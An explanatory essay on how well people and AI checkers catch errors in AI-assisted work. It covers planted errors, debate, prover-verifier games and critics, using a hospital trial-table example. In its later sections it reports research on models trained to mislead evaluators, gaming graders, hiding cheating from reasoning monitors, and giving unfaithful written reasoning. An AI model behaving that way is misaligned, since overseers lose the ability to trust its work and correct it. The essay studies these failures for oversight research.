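*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 102 students who searched for a T among similar-looking Ls. Ten percent of 250 ordinary displays contained a T. In one condition, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either in a burst in which half had a T or as probes, which all had a T and were scattered among the ordinary displays. Both versions raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent throughout.

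Becker and colleagues concluded that the students had become better at finding targets, not just more willing to report them. The low false alarm rate is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because if a student's threshold for reporting a target dropped enough to raise her hit rate from 60 to 70 percent, a false alarm rate of 1 percent would rise only to about 2 percent. But a later eye-tracking experiment supports their conclusion. Probes drew people's gaze towards items that resembled the probe targets, without changing how many items they inspected or how readily they reported a target.

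The same mechanism limits the remedy. When people searched for both a T and an O, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the probes. If the hospital planted only swapped digits, its reviewer might get better at finding swapped digits but not interim figures.

Chen and Howe tried a more ambitious version for breast screening. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. They expected one radiologist per mammogram to tell tumours from healthy tissue better than this system, for the same workload, if she used the time saved to read "catch trials". These are extra images that always contain a tumour. In their experiment, students searched artificial images, and adding catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent.

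In an experiment with blurry discs that resembled tumours, catch trials raised the hit rate, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20 percent. The students' sensitivity (d′) was about the same as with double reading. An earlier experiment, which used letters that were easier to tell from the background, gave weak evidence that d′ improved. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

Bursts of frequent targets have given mixed results. Chen and Howe describe a baggage experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 bags, 2 percent of which contained a target. The experiment interspersed ten blocks of 40 bags in which half the bags contained a target and people received feedback. People missed rare targets no more often than frequent ones, but their false alarms rose and their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) stayed about the same. Two later studies, of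 baggage screeners and of cervical cancer screening specialists, found that bursts also raised d′. The effect of a burst wears off after a few dozen items, so a reviewer with 400 cells would need several.

Planting errors therefore lowers the threshold fairly reliably, but improves d′ only sometimes. A lower threshold alone may still be worthwhile for the hospital, because a false alarm in the table only means a second look at one page, whereas one in breast screening can send a healthy woman for further tests. Suppose the hospital plants 40 errors, so that 44 of the 400 cells are wrong. If the reviewer still minimises her total mistakes, her hit rate rises from 10 to 48 percent, and she wrongly marks about seven correct cells. She would find about two of the four real errors instead of 0.4. A program would then have to restore the 40 planted cells. The hospital could also use the planted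 errors to measure her hit rate, as Gan and Gan recommend.

### Asking for more than yes or no

Epping and colleagues asked workers on a medical labelling platform for the probability that a blood cell was cancerous, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close a worker came to marking the cell. In one condition, 20 percent of the feedback items were cancerous, as in the real work, and in the other, half were.

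Balanced feedback reduced misses, mainly by striking a more even balance between misses and false alarms. Probabilities helped more, because the researchers could correct them afterwards using items with known answers:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b · ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the stated probability and q is the corrected one. A computer chooses a and b to fit the known items. If workers consistently underestimate how likely a cell is to be cancerous, a positive value of a raises all their estimates. Correcting the combined judgements of several workers substantially improved the overall trade-off between misses and false alarms, so the gain was more than a shift in threshold.

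Another option is to ask for a ranking. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people had to pick the item that looked most like the target, whether or not a target was present. The prevalence effect disappeared, but it came back in a later study that followed this choice with a yes-or-no question.

Forced choices are impractical at an airport because every bag would produce a suspect item, but they take little work for a table. The hospital could ask its reviewer for the most doubtful value in each of the 20 trials, and have someone who hasn't seen those values extract them again. If her d′ is 2 and the four errors are in different trials, each error has about a 56 percent chance of looking the most doubtful of the 20 values in its trial. She would find about two of the four on average, and only 20 values would have to be extracted again. Nobody has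 tested this on tables, and it would work less well if one trial contained several errors.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Deference needs a different remedy, and an obvious one is to have people judge before they see the AI's answer. The *EduPanel* experts rated every video before they saw the AI's ratings, and they rarely changed their own afterwards. Where the AI's rating was a planted error, they revised 21 percent of their ratings, and only 17 percent of those revisions moved towards the error. The planted errors therefore misled an expert in about 11 of 312 cases.

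That is a far better result than in Dratsch's experiment, where radiologists saw the suggestion before committing to an answer. The tasks were too different to attribute the gap to the order alone, and *EduPanel* had no group that saw the AI's ratings first. But Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that interfaces designed to make people think for themselves can reduce overreliance on AI, which is consistent with the order making a difference.

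People who commit to a judgment first may also ignore good advice. When the AI was right, the experts revised only 17 percent of their ratings. Those revisions still helped. The experts' average error on the ratings without planted errors fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, although practice may explain some of the improvement. Judging first also doesn't make up for missing knowledge. One video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation until the AI pointed out the mistake.

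Showing people several candidate answers takes less work than having them judge first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this approach by giving people an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the AI's first choice was right. When it was wrong, and people most needed to overrule it, their accuracy rose by only 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

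For the hospital, the checker would have to extract each value from the report herself before seeing the AI's value. This is double-keying with a person as the second extractor, and it loses most of the time the AI saved. She could do this for the columns that matter most, such as deaths, and check the AI's values in the other columns beside their sources.

### Better checkers and clearer errors

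Some people are much better than others at finding rare targets. Peltier and Becker cite an experiment with 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In their own study of 141 students, a few short tests of memory and attention, a measure of introversion, and a search with frequent targets together explained more than half of the variation in performance on rare ones. Higher scores predicted more hits without more false alarms. The search with frequent targets was the best single predictor. The hospital could therefore test reviewers on a table in which half the cells are wrong, which takes far less time than waiting for them to meet enough rare errors.

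Artifacts can also make errors easier to see. If a passage beside each cell raised the reviewer's d′ from 2 to 4, the formula gives a hit rate of 80 percent at a prevalence of 1 percent, even if she still sets her threshold to minimise total mistakes. No artifact in the experiments so far has come close to doubling d′ from 2. PageGuide's highlights doubled it, but only from 0.8 to 1.6. For an error that leaves no trace on the page, such as the missing liver injuries, d′ is 0, so lowering the threshold would only add false alarms.

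The sceptics are therefore right that a reviewer's signature means little by itself, but the remedies show that the share of errors she catches depends partly on how the hospital sets up the work. Under Green's proposal, the hospital would have to show that its review catches errors. If tests showed that its reviewers caught only a third of the errors, as the doctors did with their draft messages, the hospital would have to change the process rather than tell the statistician to be more careful.

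## Whether errors stay inside the pieces

Step displays, quotations, second versions and recalculation scripts divide the work into small pieces. They expose an error only if it makes a piece look wrong, and some errors don't.

### Correct cells and a wrong summary

Suppose the hospital corrects its four wrong values, so that all 400 cells match the trial reports. The summary could still mislead in several ways:

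| Error | In the hospital's review | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Three trials recorded liver injuries, but the table has no column for them | A required list of harms for every trial |
| Inconsistent definition | One column mixes deaths within 30 days and deaths within a year | The time point beside each value |
| Unstated assumption | The summary treats patients who left a trial early as survivors | The number who left each group |
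| Wrong combination | Two reports describe the same trial, so its patients count twice | A trial registration number for every report |

Counting a trial twice can change the result a lot. Suppose the 20 reports add up to 400 deaths among 5,000 treated patients and 480 among 5,000 control patients, or 17 percent fewer deaths with the drug. Two of the reports describe the same trial, in which 20 of 500 treated patients and 50 of 500 control patients died. If the hospital counts that trial once, the totals fall to 380 and 430 deaths among 4,500 patients per group, or 12 percent fewer deaths with the drug. If one report had a longer follow-up than the other, the two rows would contain different numbers, and even a reader who compared them could miss the duplicate.

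A hidden assumption can matter just as much. In the trial with 19 deaths among 150 treated patients and 31 among 150 control patients, suppose 20 treated patients left early and nobody knows what happened to them. If 12 of them died, both groups had 31 deaths and the drug made no difference.

The hospital can make each of these errors local by adding something to the table. For example, if it adds registration numbers, a program can quickly list the duplicates. But someone has to think of the right addition beforehand, and that is hardest for omissions.

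### Planted errors and missing text

AI reviewers have trouble with omissions too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial review tools. The first set of errors was too easy to find, so Litvak made it harder by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure.

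The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. At least one system caught each of 93 errors, and the seven that every system missed were all omissions. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of even one error escaping all of them would have been less than 2 percent.

One of the papers originally included details of its preregistration (a plan filed before the study) and a statement that it reported all measures, experimental conditions and exclusions. Litvak removed both. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. No system pointed this out. Litvak also cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models did badly at finding deleted passages even when they were given the original document for comparison.

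Pooling the systems would also give a human reader a lot to check. The 11 systems in Litvak's ranking made about 3,600 comments on the ten papers, including repeats, and nobody measured how many were false alarms. An AI judge decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions. The tests ran between March and June 2026, so newer models may do better.

A checklist would make some omissions easier to see, as the hospital's list of harms does. A reviewer who has to answer "Does the paper confirm that it reports every measure?" will look for the statement and find that it isn't there.

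### Errors that travel

In long tasks, an error often starts in one place and shows up in another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on research questions. The median error occurred 18 percent of the way through the run. In 85 of the runs, the error spread beyond the part of the system where it began, for example from one agent's plan to a message and then to another agent's action. In ten runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different question, so the team could fail even if it did its own work properly.

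In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but agents acted on this evidence in only seven. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. A checker has to compare the two statements to see that the second is unjustified.

The study also asked which checks could have seen the error and reached the part of the system it affected:

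| Check | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge who reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Comparing the agents' beliefs with the outside world before they act | 43% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests of the output | 21% |

The two checks at the top compare one part of the work with another, or with the original request. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the error was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated it.

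Claude, an AI model, made these judgements by reading the runs, and nobody reran the tasks with the checks in place. In 59 percent of the 88 runs that allowed a comparison, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the mistake that human annotators had marked as decisive. The percentages in the table are therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how many failures each check would prevent.

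### Pieces that still need judgement

Bowkis and colleagues argue that some tasks remain hard to judge however finely people divide them. Their main example is determining whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal. Developers can't safely release the system to find out, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as experiments on other models. Somebody then has to decide how much each experiment reveals about the new system, and could get this wrong even after verifying every number in the experiment.

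Most schemes for dividing up such work assume that one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree about some of the pieces. They still think dividing the work is worthwhile if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question how often that is true of safety research.

Experts disagree about research proposals. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. When a researcher preferred one proposal to another on the same question, researchers in the other pair shared that preference 53 percent of the time before the discussions and 49 percent afterwards, which is about chance. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68 percent, only when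 the first researcher had strong confidence in their revised scores.

Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements in which the scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that other experts would agree with the preferred choice in 77 percent of them. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed in 60 percent, and nearly all the others were close to chance. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

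A commenter on the LessWrong forum post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have only about ten minutes per proposal. With more time, they might agree more often. The scores also record what researchers preferred, not which proposals would lead to better research. Still, the discussions showed that some researchers disagreed because they had misread a proposal, and splitting proposals into smaller pieces might prevent that. Others disagreed about whether a technique would work, and would probably disagree just as much about a single paragraph describing it.

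### Ten studies and one dataset

Even when researchers judge every piece correctly, they can combine the pieces wrongly. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a drug works, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. How far to trust them together depends on why they might be wrong:

| Source of the 10 percent risk | At least six studies wrong | All ten studies right |
|---|---|---|
| Separate causes in each study | 0.015% | 35% |
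| About half from a dataset they share | 5% | 55% |
| Entirely from a dataset they share | 10% | 90% |

In every row, an average of one study in ten is wrong. But if all the risk comes from one shared dataset, the studies are right or wrong together, and a majority of them will be wrong about 680 times as often as if their errors had separate causes. A hospital that treated the studies as independent would be far too confident in the majority. It would also have too little confidence in an argument that needs all ten to be right, because a shared dataset makes that more likely.

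To tell which row applies, the checker has to know where the data came from. Checking the studies one at a time isn't enough, because each has the same 10 percent risk and its text may be identical in all three cases.

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an example of ten papers that each provide evidence that an AI system isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, they may all be wrong. Some connections, such as a shared method, are easy to find, but others are unknown. Several papers can even be dependent as a group when every pair of them is independent. Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing scheme for supervising AI handles this satisfactorily, because most assume that combining the pieces is straightforward.

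One proposal is to have an AI agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could examine more closely. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, to test whether they had captured what mattered. This would leave people fewer connections to consider. Asking an agent to pick the most important existing papers would be easier, but people would then have to trust its choice.

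### A flaw that nobody can locate

Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for different answers and break their dispute down until they reach a claim small enough for a human judge to check. Its supporters hoped that an honest debater could always lead the judge to the flaw in a dishonest argument.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this often failed when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could make an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

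Their simplest illustration uses prime numbers. Multiplying two huge primes gives a number that a quick test can show isn't prime, although finding its factors may take impossibly long. A dishonest debater who claims the number is prime can choose some value X and say that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't tell which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can then keep dividing the ranges, which produces a huge number of statements that are nearly all true.

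Barnes and Christiano found a similar method for ordinary subjects. The debater asserts a subclaim that would support the answer and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then does the same with another. After ten such subclaims for a wrong answer, at least one is almost certainly false, but the debater doesn't know which.

Random checks are unlikely to find a single flaw in a long argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal flaw, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding the flaw. The judge can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long and depend on just as many steps. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it fail.

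### Making the argument earn its probability

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a partial solution in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer, and another, the estimator, judges how likely its claims are to be true. The debate works as follows:

1. The prover divides its argument into a few subclaims.
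2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. The prover chooses one subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The prover divides that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge a claim directly.

If the prover named the right direction, it gains points in proportion to the estimator's error, and if it named the wrong one, it loses points. In rounds before the last, the estimator's newer probabilities substitute for the person's judgement.

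Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither system can identify it. The estimator can give each a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the estimator is off by about 1 point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither system can locate.

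The estimator could use the same tactic against a correct argument, so the method needs a condition called stability. If every subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then:

P(wrong conclusion) ≤ ρ · ε

Here ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims, and the limit must hold no matter how those errors are related. Suppose eight of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of them do. The conclusion fails if two of the eight are wrong. If two of the eight, chosen at random each time, are wrong, then each study is wrong a quarter of the time but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 4. For a chain of ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10, because if one step chosen at random is wrong each time, each step is wrong a tenth of the time but the conclusion always fails.

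Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate divides a claim. With three divisions, this minimum is 1/256 for the majority and 1/10,000 for the chain. Smaller rewards require more precise estimates and therefore much more computation.

This partly addresses the problem of shared datasets, because stability has to hold even if the subclaims fail together. But the estimator also has to describe how the subclaims are related. The proven limit on the computation this takes includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the prover has to divide its argument into only a few pieces at a time. The method also rejects correct arguments that have no stable version, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept in order to keep it from being fooled.

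The paper's own proof had an error in how its pieces fit together. An early version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and the main theorem didn't hold under that definition. Three co-authors found the problem and changed the definition to use each subclaim's overall probability. The corrected theorem is about idealised debaters, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with real models and human judges.

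The hospital could apply the principle without holding a debate. If its statistician doubts the summary but can't tell which trial is at fault, the AI could recalculate the result 20 times, leaving out a different trial each time, and then repeat the calculation leaving out each group in turn of trials that share patients or a laboratory. If the drug's advantage disappears in one of these calculations, she knows which trials to investigate first.

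### Writing down the links

Another approach is to make the connections between pieces separate items that people can check. Barnes and Christiano did this when debaters made claims that were each correct but misleading together. They added a separate question to each round about which answer was better given all the claims so far, which let the honest debater challenge the misleading implication.

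*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) proposes something similar for whole research projects, called a "blueprint". This is a graph that accompanies a paper and shows its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions as labelled boxes, with arrows for which boxes support, contradict or expand on others. A reviewer can examine one claim and everything that supports it without first reconstructing the argument from prose, and can attach an objection to the exact claim it concerns.

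A blueprint also has a box for premises that support a conclusion only in combination. In Ma's example, peer review has become less able to filter out bad papers because writing a paper used to take a lot of work, now takes little, and checking one still takes almost as much work as before. None of these three premises supports the conclusion alone, and three separate arrows would wrongly suggest that each does. About a dozen automatic rules flag suspicious patterns, such as a claim the author has marked as supported but that has no support in the graph.

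In the hospital's case, both reports of the duplicated trial would point to the same box, so a reader could see that they describe one set of patients. Another box could state that patients who left early count as survivors. A dataset used by ten studies would appear as one box with ten arrows leading from it. But each box has a status, such as "supported", rather than a probability, so the graph would show that the studies share a dataset without showing how much that should lower a reader's trust in them.

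The graph can also be wrong or incomplete. If the AI mistakes two reports of one trial for separate trials, it will draw two boxes. If it overlooks liver injuries, the graph will have no box for them and nothing to show that one is missing. Ma acknowledges that authors can hide the hardest part of an argument inside one vague box, and that people can fabricate a convincing graph just as they can convincing prose.

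Ma calls the claim that blueprints make checking easier a hypothesis and suggests comparing how many errors reviewers find with and without them. The hospital could run a small version of this test by planting a duplicated trial and a mixed definition in several reviews, then giving some reviewers only the tables and others the tables with graphs. For a fair test, the AI would have to draw the graphs from the faulty reviews, because a person who knew about the planted errors might draw links that revealed them.

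## Whether models can be trained to make their work easier to check

The quality of quotations, steps and graphs depends on the AI that writes them, which developers shape through training. Optimists expect that developers can reward a model for work in which a weaker checker can find the mistakes, while pessimists expect training to leave mistakes that checkers can't find. Both sides can cite experiments, and the results depend mostly on what the training rewards and what the grader can see.

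### Correct answers that nobody can follow

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, at first rewarding only correct final answers. The model solved more problems, but it began working each one several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right. They made nearly twice as many mistakes on the heavily trained model's solutions as on those of a less trained one, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

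The reward didn't depend on whether anyone could follow the solution, so nothing kept it readable. Kirchner and colleagues therefore added a reader to the training, using a prover-verifier game, an idea they took from 2021 work by Anil and colleagues. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much weaker one, the verifier, scores them. Ideally the verifier accepts the prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every wrong one, even from a prover trained to fool it (soundness). The game runs in rounds:

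1. The prover writes many solutions to problems with known answers. Some are right and some are wrong.
2. The developers train the verifier to give the right ones higher scores.
3. The prover gets one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns them for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
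4. The developers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, train a fresh verifier and start the next round.

A trick that fooled one verifier is in the next one's training data, so the sneaky prover has to find another. The reward that worked best was:

R = s · V′ if V′ > 0, and −1 otherwise

Here V′ is the solution's score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The sign s is +1 if the solution fits the role and −1 if it doesn't. A correct solution that scores 2 points above average therefore earns 2 in the helpful role and loses 2 in the sneaky role.

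Early sneaky solutions were full of nonsense, such as 45 + 90 = 110. By the third round, one solution to a problem about paint had a single error. Three rooms have 1,150 square feet of wall, and a gallon covers 400 square feet. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three. The remaining steps are correct.

### What the game gained and what it cost

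In the main human test, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgements on an equal mix of right and wrong solutions. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end they did about as well as on the original model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved far more problems. So the game kept solutions about as easy to check as before training, but didn't make them easier.

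The helpful prover also gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the helpful prover solved 60 percent of problems, while the model trained on correctness alone solved 80 percent.

The verifier's size matters too. Training worked when the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size. It became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover never became harder to fool. Nobody knows what size of verifier a hospital statistician would be comparable to. A weak reader may also be unable to follow a solution that looks coherent. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning can be coherent from one step to the next and still skip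 steps that only a strong model can fill in.

The sneaky solutions seemed to get harder for both people and the verifier to judge. The result for people comes from a pilot in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may explain it. If it holds up, the game also produces a model that is good at fooling people. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using that model to train AI critics.

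### A separate model for the write-up

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax arose because the model had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee separated these tasks. They trained a solver only to be correct, and a translator to rewrite the solver's solution for a weak verifier without changing the answer. The solver's answers were correct on 57.0 percent of test problems and the translator's on 56.9 percent, so the tax almost disappeared. Their version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3 percent, but they note that its prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its score.

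Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people, though they observed that the text became shorter and more structured. Separating the solver from the translator also creates a new risk. When the solver is wrong, the translator has to write up a wrong answer, which they acknowledge is the same task the sneaky translator has. Their training reward counters this by turning an above-average score into a penalty when the solver's answer is wrong.

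*Right in the Right Way* (2026) rewards a model for being correct and for writing solutions that a second model can't tell from human ones. People may find such work easier to check because it looks familiar, but the familiarity could also make them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

### Training on approval

All these methods need problems with known answers. Developers have no answer key for most work, so they reward what people approve of, usually through a reward model that imitates human judgements. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this affects the people who check the results. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

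| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Story questions, general user preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 30% | 48% |

After training, evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models hardly became more accurate. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the higher approval. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, had fewer of the obvious faults people look for first, and were harder to read. Wrong answers about stories had more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence.

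The story results have a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training cut off the stories so early that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was not given the stories at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder version of the flaw, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

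The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary training on approval misleads people. It is better evidence of what happens when the approval comes from a grader who can't see the source. A reviewer who approves the hospital's table without opening the trial reports is in the same position, and her approvals would be poor training data.

### The errors that remain

Training on approval can make errors harder to find even if the model never becomes more persuasive. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Half are easy to see, and reviewers catch 90 percent of them. The other half are hard to see, and reviewers catch 10 percent. If training removes exactly the errors that reviewers catch, 50 errors remain, and 45 of them are hard to see.

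| Kind of error | Hit rate | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | 90% | 50 | 5 |
| Hard to see | 10% | 50 | 45 |
| All, before training | 50% | 100 | |
| All, after training | 18% | | 50 |

The general formula for the new hit rate is:

h(after) = Σ nᵢ · hᵢ · (1 − hᵢ) / Σ nᵢ · (1 − hᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of errors of kind i before training and hᵢ is the hit rate for that kind. The output has improved, because reviewers now miss 41 errors instead of 50. But they also find only 9 errors instead of 50, so anyone who judges the model by what reviewers find will think it makes less than a fifth as many errors as before, when it really makes half as many. Bowkis and colleagues expect this pressure to hide mistakes in AI safety research.

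Which errors a reviewer misses therefore matters more than how many. If a tired reviewer misses 30 percent of all errors at random, training still discourages every kind of error, but if a reviewer never notices interim figures, training doesn't discourage errors in them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers used in training, similarly concludes that whether a model can exploit a checker's error affects the outcome more than how often the error occurs. For example, some AI judges can be led to approve a response that consists of a single colon.

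Zhu and colleagues tested for the effect at successive stages of training, using AI raters instead of people. They selected wrong answers to grade-school problems that the raters had misjudged when given no explanation, then added the model's explanation. The raters judged 72 percent of these cases correctly after the model had trained on good examples, but only 60 percent after it had trained further on preferences.

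An explanation based on selection doesn't involve a model's aims, but training may change those too. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. A model like that could tailor its work to a reviewer's known habits even if no one had rewarded that particular trick.

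### Penalising the errors people miss

The most direct test of a remedy is Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, which trains models that answer questions about images. Volunteers had 20 seconds to decide whether a statement matched a picture. Nearly everyone notices if a cloudy sky is called "clear and cloudless", but few can tell whether a boat is really wooden. The share of volunteers who judged an item correctly, a, then set the penalty for getting it wrong:

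R = 1 for a correct answer, and −k · (1 − a) for a wrong one

With k = 1, the penalty for a mistake is 0.2 on an item that 80 percent of people judged correctly and 0.8 on an item that 20 percent judged correctly. During training, a program raises or lowers k to keep the average penalty near a chosen limit.

Ten people who didn't know which version had written what then checked 100 wrong image descriptions from each version of one model.

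| Training | Questions answered correctly | Errors people detected | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 61% | 70% | 12.4 |
| Correctness only | 77% | 60% | 13.2 |
| Correctness, with the penalty | 79% | 77% | 11.8 |

Training on correctness alone removed 58 percent of the model's errors on questions that people find easy to check, but only 36 percent on the hard ones. This training did not use human approval, so what is hard for people to check may also be hard for the model to learn. With the penalty, training removed 61 percent of errors on the easy questions and 48 percent on the hard ones.

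With 100 errors per version, the drop from 70 to 60 percent could be chance. The gap between 60 and 77 percent is harder to attribute to chance. Every description in the test was wrong, so the test couldn't show how often people would flag a correct one, but people who didn't know the source had no reason to be more suspicious of one version than another.

A lower hit rate does not necessarily make a model worse to rely on. The two middle columns come from different tasks, but as a rough guide, if both applied to the same 100 outputs, people would miss about 12 errors before training, 9 after training on correctness and 5 with the penalty. The penalty also had no legibility tax, at least on this model. For the hospital's table, a developer would have to measure how often people catch each kind of error and then penalise interim figures much more heavily than stray percentages.

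### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

The steps a model shows may not be the ones that produced its answer, though a checker may assume they are. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models are nearly two years old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Zhu and colleagues summarise a more favourable result from 2026 work by Mayne and colleagues, which found that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour, though this doesn't make the answers easier to verify.

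For the hospital, this often doesn't matter. If the cell has 212 and the cited page has 221, the value is wrong however the AI arrived at it. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution, from an account of how the model really reasoned. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it has the same final answer, so a faithful translation could be a sound proof unrelated to the solver's reasoning.

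Whether an AI's stated reason is the real one matters when the reader has no source to compare it with. If the AI says it left out a trial because of poor randomisation, a statistician can check the randomisation but not whether that was the reason. The AI might have left out every trial with an unfavourable result and found a respectable reason for each. To detect this, she would have to look at the pattern of exclusions across all the trials.

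Training a model's reasoning to look good can remove whatever evidence it provides. As Pang and colleagues recount, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that agents penalised for suspicious reasoning during training could learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. This is a good argument for Kim and Lee's split, which lets developers leave the solver's reasoning alone and train only the write-up for readers.

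### Critics that point to errors

An AI critic leaves the output unchanged and points the checker to possible flaws. In an early OpenAI study, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. Larger models were also better at criticising their own work.

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. They trained it partly on programs into which people had deliberately inserted bugs. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. OpenAI could adjust how the system searched for critiques to get longer lists, which contained more real bugs but also more nonexistent ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it caught alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

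A second AI can do some of that filtering. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors in a proof and another tries to validate them. The proposer can be suspicious because the validator discards bad objections. Suppose a proposer flags 90 percent of the wrong cells in the hospital's table and 20 percent of the correct ones, and the validator keeps 90 percent of the real errors and 10 percent of the false alarms. The proposer's list has about 83 cells, of which 3 or 4 are wrong. The validator cuts the list to about 11 cells, of which 3 are wrong, and a person can check the 11 cells in a few minutes.

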